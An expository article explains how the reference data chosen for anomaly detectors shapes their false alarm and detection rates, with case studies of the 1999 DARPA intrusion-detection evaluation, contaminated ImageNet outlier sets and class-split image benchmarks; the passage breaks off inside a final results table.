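# Choosing trusted reference data for anomaly detectors, and what such data can prove

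## How a detector learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the search for items that depart from normal behaviour. Banks use it to catch payments unlike a customer's usual ones, factories use it to notice when a machine has begun to fail, and network operators use it to spot intruders. More recently, people have applied the same methods to essays, the inner workings of language models, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

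An anomaly detector compares new data with a *reference set*, which is a collection of examples of normal behaviour supplied by its builder, and flags whatever lies far from those examples. It usually contains no description of the problem itself. In practice, the examples come from a *trusted population*, meaning people, machines or sources that somebody believes to be free of the problem. Even if that belief is correct, the trusted population may differ from others in ways unrelated to the problem, and the detector cannot distinguish those differences from signs of the problem.

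### Why builders use normal data alone

An alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both good and bad data, as in a spam filter, which works when bad examples are plentiful and future ones resemble past ones. Anomalies tend to meet neither condition. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover all the ways in which things go wrong. Some anomalies, such as certain diseases, are naturally rare. Others are too expensive to produce, as when a factory would have to wreck its machines to record how they fail. Normal data, by contrast, accumulate without special effort. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, note that the computers running water plants and power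 stations control repetitive processes, and that records of normal operation are easier to collect than a broad set of attacks.

A detector fitted to normal behaviour might catch an attack that nobody has invented yet, because the attack only has to look different. No one could have labelled examples of it in advance. This is the main attraction of the approach, but it is easy to expect too much of it. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", so an anomaly need not be harmful. One of their examples is a cancer patient who survives for a very long time. A theft that looks like routine work is not an anomaly under this definition.

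### From reference set to alarm

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Collect a reference set.
2. Pick an *anomaly score*, a number that says how far an item lies from the reference set. Higher means stranger.
3. Score the reference items and put the threshold at a high quantile of their scores. At the 99th percentile, 1% of the reference items lie above it.
4. Score each new item and flag it if it exceeds the threshold.

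The *false alarm rate* is the share of problem-free items that the detector flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of items with the problem that it flags. Step 3 sets a target for the false alarm rate. The target holds for later items only if they come from the same population as the reference items and there are enough reference items. With only 100 reference items, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores.

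The recipe does not set the detection rate. As Ruff and colleagues observe, a low false alarm rate alone is easy to get by drawing a ball large enough to hold every normal point. The hard part is drawing the boundary tightly enough to miss few anomalies, without any anomalies to show how tight that is. Methods get around this by assuming something about where anomalies lie. Several well-known ones assume, often without stating it, that an anomaly is equally likely to appear anywhere in the space of possible items. That assumption fails when an intruder deliberately imitates ordinary traffic.

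Researchers use the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

The standard score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Write an item's measurements as a vector $x$, the average of the reference set as $\mu$, and its covariance matrix as $\Sigma$; the matrix records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Then

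$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

With one measurement, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between the item and the average. With several, it also accounts for which combinations of values are usual. Suppose a network operator records how many requests each computer sends and how much data it receives, scales both to a standard deviation of 1, and finds a correlation of 0.9. A computer two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1, which is unremarkable because computers that send many requests usually receive a lot of data. A computer two above on requests and two below on data has a distance of about 8.9, even though its straight-line distance from the average is the same as the first computer's.

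Ruff and colleagues note that this amounts to fitting a bell curve in many dimensions to the reference set and measuring how improbable the new item is under it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the distance to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They used the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to calculate an average for each class of image and a covariance shared by all classes. They then scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class average. In one test they fitted the score to everyday photographs and used pictures of house numbers as the strange items. Their full method reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.899 for a score based on the classifier's confidence. Items like the house numbers are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because they come from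 a different source or distribution than the reference set, even if they are harmless.

Apart from $x$, everything in the formula comes from the reference set. With another set, the same item gets another score.

### Four ways to obtain a reference set

**Hand selection** is the most direct method. Clinical laboratories use it to set the "normal range" printed beside a blood test result. *refineR*, a paper on estimating such ranges, describes the conventional method, in which laboratories recruit at least 120 apparently healthy people who meet set criteria and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their results as the limits. One healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside the range, and with 120 people, only three lie beyond each limit. In computing, *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) takes normal records from periods when the system worked as expected,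 which assumes that someone would have noticed if it had not.

Selecting reference data by hand assumes that the selector can recognise the problem and that the chosen items resemble those the detector will later check. Both assumptions are doubtful in medicine. *Indirect determination of biochemistry reference intervals using outpatient data* calls "health" a subjective term, and according to *Reference Interval Estimation from Mixed Distributions*, most patients are considerably older than the healthy volunteers, take prescription drugs and have other illnesses.

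**An unlabelled majority presumed normal** avoids the second difficulty, since the builder can take the data from the very place where the detector will work. The price is that some of the data may be bad. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of such data as a mixture,

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-},$$

where $P^{+}$ is the distribution of normal items, $P^{-}$ that of anomalies, and $\eta$ the share of anomalies. Users seldom know $\eta$. Experiments on the subject usually consider values from 0 to 20%, as *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports. The approach assumes that the problem is rare, and also that its cases lie scattered. If they resemble one another closely enough to form a dense cluster, a flexible model may learn the cluster as one more variety of normal. Laboratories that estimate their ranges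 from routine results face the first worry in an acute form, because doctors mostly order tests for people they suspect of being ill. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* suggests using outpatients rather than inpatients to lower the share of disease.

**Synthetic normal data** come from a program that generates ordinary behaviour. If people write the program's rules and leave out the problems a detector should find, the data are free of at least the problems they thought of. This approach assumes that the program reproduces the variety of real normal behaviour and leaves no mark of its own that a detector could pick up. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a generator learns from real examples, its data can cover more normal behaviour but also pass on any bad examples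 in the original data.

A detector that uses **a comparison group** treats a case as abnormal if it differs from its peers. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) looked for American hospitals that overbill Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. One of their three detectors compares a hospital's billing codes with those of hospitals that have similar patients and a similar mix of care. This assumes that the hospitals are alike in every relevant way except overbilling, and that most of them do not overbill. If every hospital in the group inflated its bills in the same way, none would stand out. Standing out does not prove guilt either. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), who compare groups of AI agents' runs in *Hodoscope*, say that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences of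 strategy.

The boundaries between these methods are not sharp. Ruff and colleagues think that a reference set whose items are all confidently known to be normal is rather rare in practice, and that people who claim to have one usually mean that most of the data are normal. Much of the data described as hand-selected is probably unlabelled data that is mostly normal.

### A worked example

Suppose a company scores every work session on its computers to catch employees who steal files. It trusts its day staff, so it builds the reference set from their sessions. The scores of those sessions follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the company sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 61.6.

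The company also has a night shift, and nobody put its sessions into the reference set. Night staff run backups and move large files, all of it legitimate, and their scores have mean 58 with the same spread. The threshold now lies only 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector flags about 23% of their sessions. If night work makes up 30% of use, the overall false alarm rate is

$$0.70 \times 1\% + 0.30 \times 23\% \approx 7.7\%.$$

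That means about 770 alarms in 10,000 honest sessions, when the company expected 100. Roughly nine in ten of the 770 come from the night shift.

A patient thief on the day shift could copy a few files at a time, so that the thefts score exactly like honest day work. The detector would then flag 1% of the thief's sessions, the same rate as for honest sessions on that shift. Against the company's real mix of honest work, the AUROC for this thief is about 0.39, worse than chance, because the honest night staff's sessions look more suspicious than the thief's.

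The company can partly fix this by adding night sessions to the reference set in their true proportion. The threshold then rises to about 67.2 and the overall false alarm rate returns to 1%. But the detection rate for a clumsier thief, whose bulk copying has a mean score of 70 and the same spread, drops from 95% to about 71%. A separate threshold for each shift would avoid some of that loss. Laboratories do the equivalent when they set ranges by age or sex, and *refineR* describes how much effort it takes to recruit enough healthy people for every subgroup. Separate thresholds also require knowing which subgroups exist. Neither change would help catch the patient thief, for whom the company would need a different score.

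### Four faults

*Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the trusted population and the population the detector is used on. It causes the night shift's alarms. The reference set contains no error in the usual sense, since every daytime session in it may be legitimate.

A *source artifact* is a feature that separates normal from anomalous test items only because somebody collected or made them differently. Suppose the company tests its detector by staging some thefts of the patient kind, and stages them all at night. The staged sessions then score around 58 because of the hour, and the detector achieves an AUROC of about 0.87 against honest day sessions by detecting the time of day. Even that AUROC goes with a detection rate of only 23% at the company's threshold, so AUROC alone can overstate how well a detector works in more than one way. Medical "two-gate" studies have a similar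 design, since they draw patients with a disease and healthy controls from two distinct populations. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) had to use this design because the condition they studied was so uncommon, but they say in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that researchers no longer recommend it beyond the very first evaluation of a test.

*Contamination* means undetected cases of the problem in the reference set. If 2% of the company's reference sessions were bulk copying that nobody noticed, the 99th percentile would move from 61.6 to about 70, and the detection rate for bulk copying would fall from 95% to about half. Contamination affects some real detectors much more than others. Ozbek and colleagues added attack records to the normal training data of eleven detectors for a water-treatment testbed, in amounts from 1% to 10% of that data. Performance fell most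 for detectors that judge an item by its distance from its neighbours or by how crowded its neighbourhood is, while several simpler detectors stayed fairly stable. Good performance on clean data did not predict which detectors would tolerate contamination.

Training data can be cleaned before the detector learns from it. Masakuna and colleagues train a small network to reconstruct each training item and remove items whose reconstructions change unusually in the early rounds of training. They report an average gain of 11.2% in F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They treat unusual training items as harmful noise, though they acknowledge that a rare item may occasionally carry useful information. Cleaning could remove the records of thieves but also those of a night shift small enough to look unusual, which would replace contamination with selection bias.

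*Evaluation circularity* means testing a detector on data chosen or labelled by the same judgement as its training data, so that errors in that judgement go undetected. If the company believes that day staff represent everyone, it will also draw its honest test sessions from them, and will measure a false alarm rate of 1% when the true rate is 7.7%. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own study. They kept the test data clean to isolate the effect of bad training data, which may understate failures when the same curation error affects all the data. In medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes separately recruited controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Testing on such controls makes false alarms look rarer than they are.

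An outside record can provide an independent check on a detector, though such records are seldom complete. Shekhar and colleagues compared their combined ranking of hospitals with US Department of Justice press releases about fraud cases. About one hospital in twenty nationwide appears in the releases, compared with 21 of the 50 ranked most suspicious. That is good evidence that the ranking finds something real. The other 29 are harder to interpret because the department has limited capacity, so a hospital missing from the releases may be honest or may not have been investigated.

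## Network traffic made to be free of attacks: the 1999 DARPA test

Builders who have no trustworthy source of normal data can try to generate it. The best-known attempt was at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which tested intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its researchers used software to generate ordinary traffic on a closed network. Because they launched every attack themselves, they knew which traffic was harmless and had little reason to worry about hidden attacks in the training data. Even so, anomaly detectors trained on that traffic seemed much more effective than they were.

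### A simulated air base

Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) describe the second round in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. The test network imitated the traffic between a small, fictional Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote computers, and a few physical machines emulated thousands. The researchers then attacked four computers and a router on the base more than 200 times, using 58 types of attack.

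Participants first received three weeks of data. Two weeks contained no attacks and served as the reference set for anomaly detectors, while the third contained labelled attacks for tuning. The attack-free weeks were new in 1999. According to Lippmann, Haines and colleagues in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, people involved in the 1998 round had asked for them because that year's training data contained attacks throughout.

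Eight research groups then ran 18 systems on two further weeks of unlabelled traffic. A system scored a detection if it identified the right victim within 60 seconds of the attack, and any other alarm counted as false. Most systems raised well under 10 false alarms a day. The best system in each category found on average only 19% of new attacks, against 72% of old attacks made without stealth, and all 18 systems missed ten attack types. Many of the systems relied on rules written for known attacks, so these results made a good case for anomaly detection, and researchers could try it on this data for free.

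### Why the laboratory simulated its traffic

*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes three plans for obtaining the test traffic. The first was to record a working network while attacking parts of it, which would have exposed private information and might have damaged systems that people needed. The second was to remove everything private from recorded traffic and then insert attacks. This would have required checking every email and file transfer, and the researchers doubted that they could insert attacks without leaving artifacts. They therefore chose the third plan, which was to build the traffic from scratch.

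Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, a letter to a data-mining newsletter, gives a reason for simulation that, unlike these, concerns the purity of the reference set. He points out that nobody can know the intention behind every connection on a real network, and that if anyone could, there would be no need for research on intrusion detection. On this view, simulation was the only way to guarantee clean traffic, but the harmless traffic it produced could still be less varied than on a real network.

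### McHugh's criticism

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh asked whether the simulated traffic had that variety. Lincoln Laboratory had said that its traffic resembled that of Air Force bases, but McHugh could find few of the statistics behind the claim. He thought this omission was especially serious for false alarms. Because false alarms come from harmless traffic, the evaluators needed to show that a detector would raise about as many on simulated traffic as on real traffic. Nothing in the published record showed this.

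McHugh also had specific reasons to doubt the simulated traffic. Real networks carry a lot of "crud", the engineers' term for odd but innocent packets produced by badly written software. Some of it looks just like an attack, and McHugh saw no sign that the simulation included it. The simulated traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that he examined, compared with around 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations.

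Lincoln Laboratory had partial answers. Lippmann and colleagues say the traffic level matched what they measured at one base in 1998. They had also set the frequency of certain words in mail, logins and file transfers to produce about as many false alarms as the Air Force's existing detector did in operation. But this check on keywords gives little assurance about a detector that watches addresses or packet headers. The evaluators themselves warned that their false alarm rates "may not represent operational false alarm rates at any location".

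McHugh used a section heading to ask whether the data's artificiality mattered, and answered "Perhaps and perhaps not". He put the burden of proof on the evaluators and did not claim to have shown that the results were wrong.

### A detector that should not have worked

Mahoney and Chan (2003) settled much of the question in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They had built several anomaly detectors with this data and noticed that some detections made no sense. To find out how easy the test was, they wrote a detector they thought was too crude to work.

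The detector reads one byte, which can take 256 values, from each packet sent to open a connection to the base. During training it records which values occur. Afterwards it raises an alarm at any value it has not recorded, at most once a minute. Mahoney and Chan tried it on different bytes in the first two weeks of data, kept the promising versions, trained those on the third week and ran them on the final test.

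The best version used the third byte of the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of the 177 attacks visible in that traffic, or 45%, with 43 false alarms over the two weeks. The four leading systems of 1999 detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

Many of those 79 detections were attacks on public web and mail servers. Such servers receive connections from unfamiliar addresses all day, so an unfamiliar address should not be suspicious. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from the main server of a university computer science department, in both training and test. The same version now raised no alarms, true or false, because with real visitors in the reference set, no value of that byte was new.

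### Too few values

To see why the crude detector had done so well, Mahoney and Chan compared the attack-free weeks with ten weeks of traffic from the university server by counting how many different values each field took.

| Field | Simulated traffic | University server |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addresses of computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| First four bytes of connection options | 1 | 103 |
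| Window size (how much data a sender will accept at once) | 7 | 523 |
| Time-to-live | 9 | 177 |
| Programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of the SSH remote-login program | 1 | 32 |

The university sample was larger, with about 210,000 connection requests compared with 51,000 in the simulation, and was recorded three years later. Neither difference comes close to explaining why it had 24,924 addresses and the simulation only 29. Half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, whereas 53% of the real ones appeared only in the second half of the recording. The real traffic also had the crud that McHugh had found lacking in the simulation, including corrupted packets, malformed commands and a web request with "Connection" misspelled.

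The effect on a detector is easy to work out for the four that Mahoney and Chan had built earlier. These give a value never seen in training the score

$$\frac{t\,n}{r},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $r$ the number of different values among them, and $t$ the time since the field last took a new value. After the training sequence AABBB, a first C has $n=5$, $r=2$ and $t=3$, so it scores 7.5. The idea is that a new value is more surprising in a field that has hardly ever produced one. For sender addresses, $n/r$ is about 1,750 in the simulated traffic and about 8 in the university's. With the same $t$, an unfamiliar address therefore scores some 200 times higher in the simulation. An attack from a new address stands out sharply there, and few harmless visitors arrive to set off false alarms.

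In a second version of the report, titled *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) concluded that the likely problem was too few independent sources of traffic. Real traffic varies because it comes from thousands of machines running different software, while the simulation had a few machines using thousands of names. They also checked whether each simulated computer behaved too regularly, but the connection requests from the simulated base's Solaris machine were nearly identical to those from the university's server, which ran the same operating system, and equally monotonous. The timing of the traffic was not obviously at fault either, since the simulation was about as bursty as the real network.

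### The time-to-live values

The time-to-live field in each packet revealed attacks for a reason unrelated to variety among visitors. This field is a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. Mahoney and Chan found that seven unrelated types of attack in the simulation had values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training traffic. Brugger gives the usual values for harmless packets as 254 and 127, each one higher.

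Mahoney and Chan attribute the difference in the counter to the laboratory's use of separate physical machines to generate the attacks and the ordinary traffic, even where both carried the same sender address. The counter then reflected the layout of the test network. This is a clear example of a source artifact, because the value is unrelated to what the attack does.

Later accounts sometimes overstate this flaw. Brugger writes that all the malicious packets had the two telltale values. The one-byte detector, set to monitor time-to-live, caught 24 of the 177 attacks with four false alarms, though some attacks send no packets of the kind it examined. Once real traffic was mixed in, it caught five attacks, with 43 false alarms.

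Other artifacts came from how the laboratory had written particular attacks. The only mail sessions in the simulation that skipped the usual greeting were two attacks, so a rule requiring a greeting would catch both. But at the university, about 3% of mail sessions skipped it too. The laboratory also wrote its own imitation of a flooding attack, and the imitation's packets contained checksum errors that the real attack would not produce.

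### Mixing in real traffic

Lincoln Laboratory's attacks were expensive to make and mostly realistic, so Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping them and fixing the background traffic. They shifted the timestamps of the university traffic so that it seemed to arrive during the simulation, with one real hour for each simulated hour.

They left the simulated background in place, and a short argument shows why it does little harm. Suppose a field takes $r_S$ different values in the simulated traffic and $r_R$ in the real traffic. The number in the mixture, $r_M$, satisfies

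$$\max(r_S, r_R) \;\le\; r_M \;\le\; r_S + r_R.$$

Over the full samples, the number of distinct sender addresses in the mixture, $r_M$, lies between 24,924 and 24,953. Where the simulation has far too few values, the mixture has almost exactly as many as the real traffic, and new values keep appearing at the real rate.

The argument fails for any field that the real traffic does not fill. The university server had no traffic from telnet, an old remote-login program, so a detector would still learn its telnet rules from the simulation alone. All the real packets also went to one address, the server's own. A detector could use that address to model real and simulated traffic separately, and the artifacts would survive in the simulated part. To prevent these problems, Mahoney and Chan had to change either the rules or the data for each detector. For one detector, they spread the real packets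 at random across the four victim machines. For others, they removed the telnet rules. They could not test for oddities in the destination address.

Mahoney and Chan ran five detectors on both versions. SPADE, the only one they had not written, looks for rare combinations of addresses and ports. PHAD and NETAD examine individual packets, while ALAD and LERAD examine whole connections. For each detection, they also judged whether the feature that triggered it was sensibly related to the attack. For example, an unfamiliar address counted as sensible for password guessing, but not for an attack on a public web server.

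| Detector | Simulated traffic: detected | of which plausible | Mixed traffic: detected | of which plausible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

All figures are out of 177 attacks, with 100 false alarms allowed (apparently 200 for SPADE, because it detected so few attacks). NETAD, the most successful detector, fell from 72% to 23%. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies*, Mahoney reports that his best system detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorised users at 10 false alarms a day, but he immediately calls the result misleading because the background traffic was simulated.

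The share of plausible detections rose for every detector, as one would expect if the real traffic had hidden artifacts. The judgement of plausibility is the weakest part of the study. Mahoney and Chan call their guidelines "somewhat subjective", and they already suspected which fields were at fault when they applied them. But finding artifacts was against their own interest, since four of the five detectors were theirs and the study undermined most of their published results.

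The number of plausible detections also fell, from 61 to 27 for NETAD, so the simulation had made real signs of attack easier to see as well. LERAD shows one way this happens. It learns rules from most of the training data and discards any rule that raises an alarm on the last tenth. It discarded 10–20% of its rules on simulated traffic and about half on mixed traffic. It caught 26 attacks mainly by sender address on the simulated data, eight of them plausibly, but none that way on the mixed data.

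Detection rates might have fallen somewhat less if the real university traffic had been clean. Although a firewall protected the server, Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests by hand, including probes for a back door left by the Code Red worm. They had only one server for comparison and said they could not generalise to other networks.

### Live networks and changing traffic

Data-mining researchers kept using the data despite the criticism. The KDD Cup of 1999, a data-mining contest, had used a processed version of the 1998 traffic, and eight years later Brugger complained that researchers in that field were still publishing results on it. Network security researchers had mostly stopped using it by then, and several told him they would reject any paper that relied on it alone. In his own tests of Snort, which searches for the signatures of known attacks, Brugger still found the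 detections informative, but not the false alarms.

If Sommer and Paxson are right, better simulation would not have removed the underlying difficulty. They argue in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen, but an intrusion detector trained on normal data has to recognise things that are new to it, so its reference set must cover nearly everything harmless. This is very hard with network traffic, because its volume and mix of applications can vary widely within hours, even on a single network. The university server fits their description, since more than half the addresses it would see had yet to appear after five weeks of recording.

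Source artifacts have also turned up outside network traffic. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of them. In one of their examples, researchers commonly assemble harmless Android apps and malware from a large public collection, in which the harmless apps come mostly from Google's own store and the malware mostly from Chinese stores. As with the time-to-live values, a classifier can then score well on the test by learning which store an app came from, but a user who installs a harmless app from a Chinese store gets a false alarm.

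Even a reference set recorded on the right network goes out of date, because people install new software, machines move, and behaviour that was rare last year becomes routine. Han, Wang and colleagues call this "normality shift" in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023). Their method compares a detector's scores on old and new normal data, tests whether the two differ by more than chance, and picks out the examples that contribute most to the difference so that the detector can learn from them. An operator need not relabel everything, but somebody still has to confirm that the new examples are harmless, and on a live network an intruder's traffic may be among them.

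## Image benchmarks that define normal by class label

Nobody can vouch for every connection on a live network, but people have already labelled millions of photographs by what they show. A researcher can therefore call the images with certain labels normal, fit a detector to them, and know which test images it should flag. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to build such a test. A *cross-dataset* test takes normal images from one dataset and anomalies from another, as Lee and colleagues did in 2018 with everyday photographs and house numbers. A *class-split* test treats some classes in a single dataset as normal and the others as anomalous. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and a researcher might treat nine as normal and use the tenth for anomalies.

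### Anomalies from another dataset

Two image datasets usually differ in more than what their pictures show, because different people collected, cropped and resized them. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) points out that low-level image statistics are enough to tell CIFAR-10 from a set of house numbers or a set of scenes. A detector can therefore pass the test by recognising the dataset, much as a detector could spot some of the simulated attacks of 1999 from a counter in the packet header. House numbers also differ from animals in content, but the AUROC does not show which difference the detector used.

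A detector can do badly even when the datasets are very different. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used CIFAR-10 to train PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, and treated improbable images as anomalous. The AUROC was 0.158 when the anomalies were images of house numbers, because the model usually gave them a higher probability than new CIFAR-10 images. Lee and colleagues' score had separated similar images almost perfectly.

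*OpenOOD* (2022), a project that standardises these tests, distinguishes far anomalies, which differ from the normal images in both style and meaning, from near ones, which differ only in meaning. When the normal images come from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, house numbers are far anomalies and CIFAR-10 images are near ones. According to its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), most of the anomaly sets used in earlier research were far. Near anomalies are harder to detect, but they are also more likely to actually belong to a normal class.

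### Outliers that were not outliers

This happened on a large scale with ImageNet-1k, the standard collection for image recognition research. Its thousand classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to find photographs with none of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used sets of supposed outliers. They accepted an image as an outlier only if it contained no object from the thousand classes, even in the background, and they ignored unclear cases.

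| Set of supposed outliers | Share showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---:|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps were clear from the labels. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Others appeared only in individual photographs, such as a "striped" texture image that showed a zebra.

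Images labelled as outliers penalise the better detector when they also contain objects from a normal class. In a photograph of a fruit bat, a strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and this counted as failing to flag an outlier. A weaker classifier mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to count as detecting the outlier.

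Image researchers often set a detector's threshold to let through 95% of normal images, a false alarm rate of 5%, and report the share of outliers it misses. A perfect detector that treated the 57% of Species images with ImageNet objects like any other ImageNet images would let through 95% of them, and so would appear to miss about 54% of the set.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the apparent miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for a score based on the classifier's confidence and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. For Places, the rates fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated images had therefore made both methods look worse than they were, and had affected the Mahalanobis distance more. Most of their evidence that contamination distorts comparisons consists of such widening gaps between methods, rather than changes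 in which method performs best.

They then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Many decisions depended on how a class was defined. They ruled out Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's orangutan class could include them, but they judged that northern elephant seals, which lack external ears, are not sea lions. To remind themselves of the thousand ImageNet classes, they displayed the five that a classifier ranked highest for each image. This probably helped them find many objects from those classes, but any that they missed and that were not in the classifier's top five would still be in the set.

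OpenOOD v1.5 now tests ImageNet detectors on NINCO and four older sets: SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (Lee and Kang, 2026, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*). In the 2023 audit, at least a quarter of the images checked from SSB-hard, and at least a quarter of those from Textures, showed ImageNet objects. Researchers also use ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

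Checking outliers by hand removes contamination, but they can still come from a different source than the normal images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, note that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD take their outliers from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1k. They looked instead among 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators had been unable to match to any of the thousand classes. They kept 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Among detectors built on classifiers trained for ImageNet, the best missed 64.4% of these images at a false alarm rate of 5%. For one leading classifier, the best detector missed 3.8 times as large a share as on NINCO.

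Part of that increase may come from removing the difference in source. But the images are also unusually confusing, since people once accepted all of them as ImageNet objects, and more than half show something closely related to the class on their original label. The comparison cannot separate the two causes.

### When a held-out class looks normal

All the images in a class-split test come from one dataset, so they don't differ in source. But the test relies on the boundary between two labels also being a boundary in the data. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) gives a simple counterexample in which pictures of birds are normal and all others are anomalies. Backgrounds take up most of a picture, so a bird on grass looks unusual, while an aeroplane against the sky does not. Ruff and colleagues also observe that pictures of different objects can be close in raw pixels if their backgrounds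 are similar.

Ascárate and colleagues studied tests in which each class of a dataset takes a turn as the anomaly while all the others, without their labels, form the reference set. This set mixes very different classes and includes many unusual images, such as familiar objects in strange poses or lighting. A held-out class can therefore lie closer to the bulk of the normal data than many normal images do. If the class is fairly uniform and resembles the common images, it will get lower anomaly scores than the unusual normal ones.

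A small calculation shows how this can reverse a detector. Take three classes whose values on a single measurement follow bell curves with the same centre. Two classes are uniform, with a standard deviation of 1, and the third is varied, with a standard deviation of 5. The anomaly score is the distance from the centre. For two such curves with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the probability that a random item from the first lies farther out than one from the second is

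$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

If one of the uniform classes is the anomaly, half of the normal items come from the other uniform class and half from the varied one, so the AUROC is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.126 \approx 0.31$. If the varied class is the anomaly, the AUROC is 0.87. Knowing the exact distribution of normal items would not help. In both cases their density falls with distance from the centre, so a score based on density would rank items in the same order as one based on distance.

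To predict when a dataset has this problem, Ascárate and colleagues measure how thoroughly its classes mix. For an image $i$ with label $y_i$, they find the set $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours and calculate the share with a different label:

$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i].$$

The average over all images is the dataset's *class leakage*. It is 0 if neighbours always share a label, and about 0.9 if ten equally large classes are completely mixed.

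The experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), each with ten classes. Three standard detectors took as input either raw pixels or the codes of a neural network trained to compress the normal images. Each row below summarises 30 AUROCs, one for each combination of the three detectors and ten choices of anomaly.

| Dataset | Representation | Class leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | Direction instability |
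|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | codes | 0.23 | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 0.79 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | codes | 0.84 | 50% | 0.63 |

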